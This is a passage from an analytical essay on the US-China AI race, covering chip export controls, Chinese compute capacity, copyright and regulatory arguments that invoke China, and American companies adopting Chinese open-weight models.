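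Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia cannot have counted all 600,000 in its $2.4 billion of sales, because they would then have sold for at most $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs.

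Kress did not explain the halt. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Beijing's restrictions are the more likely cause, given the stock in Hong Kong, though BIS had announced its new rule on data centers two days earlier.

Fried's story was accurate about Nvidia's plans, and she was right to be cautious about Beijing. Because deliveries were small, neither side's prediction about the H200 was properly tested. China received far fewer than the three million chips in CFR's warning, and Huawei did not face the competition that Krishnan hoped would weaken it.

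### Whether scarcity slows Chinese labs or makes them efficient

In January 2025, Axios suggested that limits on chip sales to China had both helped preserve the American lead and made Chinese labs more efficient. Axios didn't sell chips or AI models, but OpenAI was already its business partner.

Others have since made only the second half of that argument. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that labs can now improve AI through better algorithms and model designs as well as better hardware. It attributes DeepSeek's success to good memory management and training on artificially generated data. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that the chip curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient".

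DeepSeek's work on V3 gives this some support. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which exchanges data with neighboring chips more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere, and its engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while the data moved. An American lab with faster chips had less reason to write such software. But Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023, so V3 is a poor test of the tighter limits that followed.

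Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, complained in 2024 that chip bans, not a lack of money, were holding the company back. Because DeepSeek had money but couldn't buy the chips he wanted, it had a strong reason to get more out of each one. The low training cost of V3 therefore fits with a real shortage, and Liang evidently expected to do better without one. As the head of a Chinese company, he had a reason to complain about American rules, but saying they were effective was unlikely to help get them repealed.

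A chip shortage can make a lab more efficient and still leave it behind. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the shortage pushes the Chinese lab to get three times as much out of each chip. The Chinese lab still has only 30 percent of the American lab's effective computing power. If it then publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, the American lab can adopt them and regain its tenfold advantage.

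A tenfold gap in computing power need not mean a huge gap between models. Each improvement takes a larger increase in computing than the last, and labs that are behind can copy what the leaders have worked out. This helps explain how the best Chinese models stayed only months behind even though Chinese labs had far fewer chips. The shortage is easier to see when a lab has to serve customers, as when Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers days after it unveiled Kimi K3.

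### China's compute in late 2026

A Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how large the shortage is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though Horinger is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. They blame export controls for Huawei's weak chips, since China has plenty of energy.

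Estimates of Huawei's total production support the conclusion drawn from this one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith's figures put Huawei at only 1% to 2% of American production. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These estimates also weaken Krishnan's argument, because a company that can make so few chips is unlikely to lack buyers.

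Chinese labs have never relied on Huawei alone. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, a third of the country's computing power and eight times Horinger's capacity. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This complicates the lesson of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026). The article pointed to smuggled chips and to Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had trained on the output of Anthropic's models. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the chip controls, and BIS was investigating, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. If the allegations are true, K3 is evidence of how well a Chinese lab can do when it gets around the controls, and much weaker evidence that it can manage without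 American chips.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing may provide a better test. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. This forecast comes from unnamed people, was reported when the rule was one week old, and assumes the worst case. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licenses, and BIS may grant some. Still, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay if it could make up for lost chips with cleverer methods.

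Another Beijing lab, Z.AI, was already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the project said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. But the same person blamed the existing delay partly on American labs' defenses against distillation, so the chip limits are not the only cause. On November 23 Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match models with two to three trillion.

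## How the race with China was used in arguments over AI policy

On March 25, 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, Fried asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, what material the company trained its models on. Lehane said it used "data that is appropriately accessible and available". When Fried pressed him on whether that included copyrighted work, he brought up the competition with China, which he called "a bit of a zero-sum game". He asked whether people wanted a world built on authoritarian AI, with no copyright, no fair use and no freedoms. His answers come from Axios's unsigned account of the exchange.

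Lehane's answer was odd because he counted the loss of copyright among the dangers of a Chinese victory while asking for looser copyright at home. He was not quite contradicting himself, because American copyright law includes fair use, which permits limited use of protected work without the owner's permission. OpenAI wanted the government to declare that training an AI model qualifies.

### The copyright argument

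OpenAI had made the same case in a memo to the White House earlier that month, and Lehane called copyright "a national security issue" in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers can train on whatever they like, that copyright limits could make the U.S. lose the race, and that the winner will set the rules for everyone else. It concluded that American law should therefore permit training on copyrighted material.

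Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025) notes that China has a long record of violating copyright. But American companies had also trained on almost anything they found on the open web, including, in some cases, known archives of pirated work. The American companies' greater risk of losing in court is a much better argument than the complaint that China cheats. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counted 38 open copyright cases against AI developers in the U.S., in which plaintiffs wanted damages, the destruction of data sets and the retraining of models. If Chinese labs have less to fear from such suits, a run of defeats would hurt only the American side.

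Lehane put the second premise this way: "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world." In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, the historian Hal Brands (2025) made a similar claim about great powers in general, writing that the country that leads in an era's main technologies tends to set that era's rules. Europe is a partial counterexample, because American companies led the world in AI and still had to deal with European rules and fines. However, the American lead did bring some influence over those rules. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules, and that Europe was eager for access to the most advanced American models.

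The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fried had disputed this five days before the interview in her Axios article *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* (2025), pointing out that AI companies could pay for the material and that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta were already doing so. Axios had an interest in this argument because OpenAI was paying it under an agreement of this kind, which the article disclosed.

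Later events in the U.S. were a rough test of this argument. Congress did not pass the law OpenAI wanted, and when the White House published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, people at another Axios conference complained that its section on copyright was unclear. That left the courts to decide. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, though one said such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* predicted "enormous implications" for the competition with China. Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, but still had the leading publicly available model by December 2026.

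Anthropic remained in the race despite a large copyright settlement, but that settlement concerned pirated copies. No American court had ordered a leading lab to stop training on copyrighted work altogether, and the main suits by authors and publishers against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026. OpenAI's prediction concerned a complete loss of fair use, which has not happened.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not necessarily follow. Fried gave the example of Chinese companies, which can get more data from cameras and other sensors because the state watches its citizens so closely. That data could help them build AI for the physical world, so the same reasoning would support allowing widespread surveillance in the U.S. An OpenAI supporter could reply that mass surveillance does far more harm than training on novels. That reply is reasonable, but it requires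 weighing the value of each protection against how much it would set the U.S. back in the race, which Lehane did not do in his answer.

Opponents of OpenAI's proposal also appealed to American power. More than 400 entertainers, including Paul McCartney and Ben Stiller, signed a letter warning that AI leadership must not come at the expense of creative industries that support 2.3 million American jobs and give the country "soft power abroad". Vermillio, a start-up that helps owners of protected work make money from it, used ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's proposals. According to its response, several could violate Americans' rights.

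### How the argument spread in Washington

Fried's surveillance example had a precedent in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the U.S. would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense companies soon used it to ask for military spending. In 2021 a national commission led by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, used it to call for more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

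By 2024, opponents of AI regulation were also citing the race with China. California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments to the White House in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington know they can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

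In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits of AI companies. But by March 2025, OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI rules in exchange for voluntary testing.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. The article nevertheless criticizes Anthropic's Dario Amodei along with the others. Its history explains why the argument became popular but doesn't show that the argument is false, since companies can also profit from true claims.

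### Opposite policies from the same premise

Speakers at the Axios AI+ conference in Washington on September 17, 2025 made several versions of the argument. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the winning nation's values would dominate AI, and that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. He had just introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary relief from regulations. He still hoped to block state AI laws, although Congress had dropped that measure from a large budget bill, Axios (2025) reported in its summary of the event.

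Navrina Singh, chief executive of Credo AI, told Fried almost the reverse. If the U.S. talked about innovation without governance and trust, she said, "we should really count ourselves out". Credo AI sells tools for AI governance, so Singh would gain if companies agreed. She distinguished governance, by which she meant a company understanding its risks and keeping to its own standards, from new laws, so she was not asking for the regulation that Cruz opposed. Axios included this distinction in the website version of the story but left it out of the next morning's newsletter, which makes Singh and Cruz seem further apart than they were.

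White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told Dan Primack that "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world's AI use that runs on American chips, models and applications. He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens that models process. Amodei wanted to win the same race by withholding chips from China.

An unsigned comment under the story called the race "an all-purpose card to play in debates about AI policy". That is fair, because "the U.S. must win" is a goal that supports a policy only when someone adds a claim about how countries win. Cruz assumed that safety rules slow developers down, and Singh assumed that distrust keeps customers away. Amodei thought computing power was the deciding factor, while Krishnan thought it was sales. Most of the real disagreement is about these claims, which people can check.

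The evidence on Cruz's claim is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI labs, much like laws in California and New York. They are unlikely to have done so if they expected the reports to make them lose the race. But big labs can afford compliance staff more easily than start-ups can, and Lehane had another motive, since he hoped that similar laws in large states would add up to a national standard.

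Singh's claim has problems too, because many people evidently use AI without trusting what it will do to the country. A University of Pennsylvania poll in 2026 found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. At the 2025 conference, the software company Intuit, one of the sponsors, said that over 90% of the small businesses it had surveyed were using AI in some way.

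Officials also drew similar lessons from very different assessments of who was ahead. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety. In July 2026 he used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to argue again for light regulation, according to Axios' *Friday's technology stories* (2026). Trump had called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but in a clip that Brookings played in June 2026 he said the U.S. was leading China "by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the size of the U.S. lead made it possible to discuss AI safety with Beijing.

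Lehane also changed his position. In May 2026, fourteen months after describing a zero-sum game to Fried, he proposed a global system of AI governance that might include China.

### Rosenberg's case against the race

Trump spoke of a race most openly in July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He said America had started the race and "is going to win it". A few days later, Fried's newsletter led with Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, an essay that called the race "a convenient fiction". Neither the newsletter nor the website version shows who wrote the essay, but Axios had credited it to Scott Rosenberg in its morning newsletter the day before.

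Rosenberg's main objection was that nobody had said where the race ends. "Put a man on the moon" is a goal anyone can understand, whereas AI companies promise a machine smarter than people and disagree about what "smart" means. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, later made the same objection in *The Bitter Lessons*. He compared the U.S. and China to ships sailing toward a place neither can describe, though both suspect it would be better to arrive first.

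China may not have the same goal as the U.S. Its main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services and does not mention AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes the country as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). But R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared with Chan, thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in China than in the U.S., where he saw it mostly as a justification for policies chosen for other reasons.

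Rosenberg also argued that nobody could measure who was ahead. Measurement has since improved, but not enough to settle the question. In May 2026, a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. In June, Edelman said the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you asked.

Rosenberg's historical examples are less convincing. He wrote that past races had brought victories that did not last long or mean much. The space race fits that description, since both countries stopped sending people to explore new places soon after the moon landings. The atomic bomb doesn't, because although Germany had surrendered before the U.S. used it, as Rosenberg noted, Japan had not, and the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until four years later.

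Rosenberg called the American lead "largely meaningless" because AI companies copy each other's advances so quickly. The best Chinese models have stayed only months behind, though whether that gap matters depends on what a country can do in those months.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The best reply to Rosenberg is that a lead can be valuable even in a race with no finish line, and computer security is the clearest case. A flaw in widely used software is useful to an attacker until someone fixes it. If one country's AI can exploit such flaws six months before its rival's can, that country can use the time to fix its own systems or break into its rival's.

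In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws but found its practical benefit in discovering them unclear. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the U.S. and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was "months" away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models was partly why the warning was urgent.

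Some officials believe AGI would greatly speed up military research and might let the first country to build it disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Nobody has shown that this is possible. Ordinary military power depends heavily on putting technology to use. At the September 2025 conference, Steve Simoni, president of the defense company Allen Control Systems, said the U.S. was behind China and other countries on drone warfare, even though it had the best AI models.

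The danger that makes a lead valuable is also a reason for caution. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone, because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. The case for a lead therefore helps Cruz less than he might expect, because if a model can cripple a government, testing it before release is worth some delay.

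The winner of the race might also set technical standards. Lawfare notes that Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by claiming that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Edelman, who worked on wireless policy in the Obama White House, cited 5G mobile networks as a warning because the U.S. built them widely but depended on equipment made elsewhere. He blamed standard-setting, manufacturing and a lack of timely investment. On this view, having the best model matters less than having the one everyone builds on, which is close to what Krishnan meant by market share.

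### Chinese models in American companies

By Krishnan's measure, the U.S. was losing some ground at home by late 2026. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists the chairmen's examples, which were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies had privately told Edelman that they were uncomfortable with Chinese models but used them because they cost 5% as much as American ones and were good enough for the work.

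Rosenberg wrote in 2025 that the U.S. and its allies would "never just switch over" to Chinese suppliers, even if Chinese AI became better, because of cultural and language differences. His prediction has not failed outright, since the companies in the chairmen's report have not all abandoned American models. But language proved a small obstacle for a model that writes fluent English and code, and price mattered more than he expected.

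How bad it is for the U.S. when American companies use Chinese models depends on which layer of the AI stack one counts. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on Nvidia chips in an American data center, the chips and the application are American and only the model is Chinese. The company does not have to pay the Chinese developer. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones, so he could call this a partial success. The chairmen saw a security risk that would take years to remove.

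Krishnan's suggestion of counting tokens would not settle the question either, because companies that run open-weight models on their own machines do not have to report their usage. Axios called the idea "aspirational" in 2025, and the spread of open-weight models has made a reliable count even harder.

Abroad, Chinese developers often supply computing infrastructure with their models, free or at a much lower cost. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared this to Huawei's expansion. The Trump administration persuaded 35 countries to sign a declaration on AI as part of an American-led supply-chain group, but signing does not commit them to buying American models. The administration had also put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which gave foreign customers a reason to worry about being cut off.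 Saif Khan, another former Commerce official, expected much of the world to lean toward Chinese open-weight models as a result.

The House chairmen wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models to replace them. A ban would raise the American share of government work, but the American models would have to compete for other customers on price and quality. The best of these available in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, still trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.
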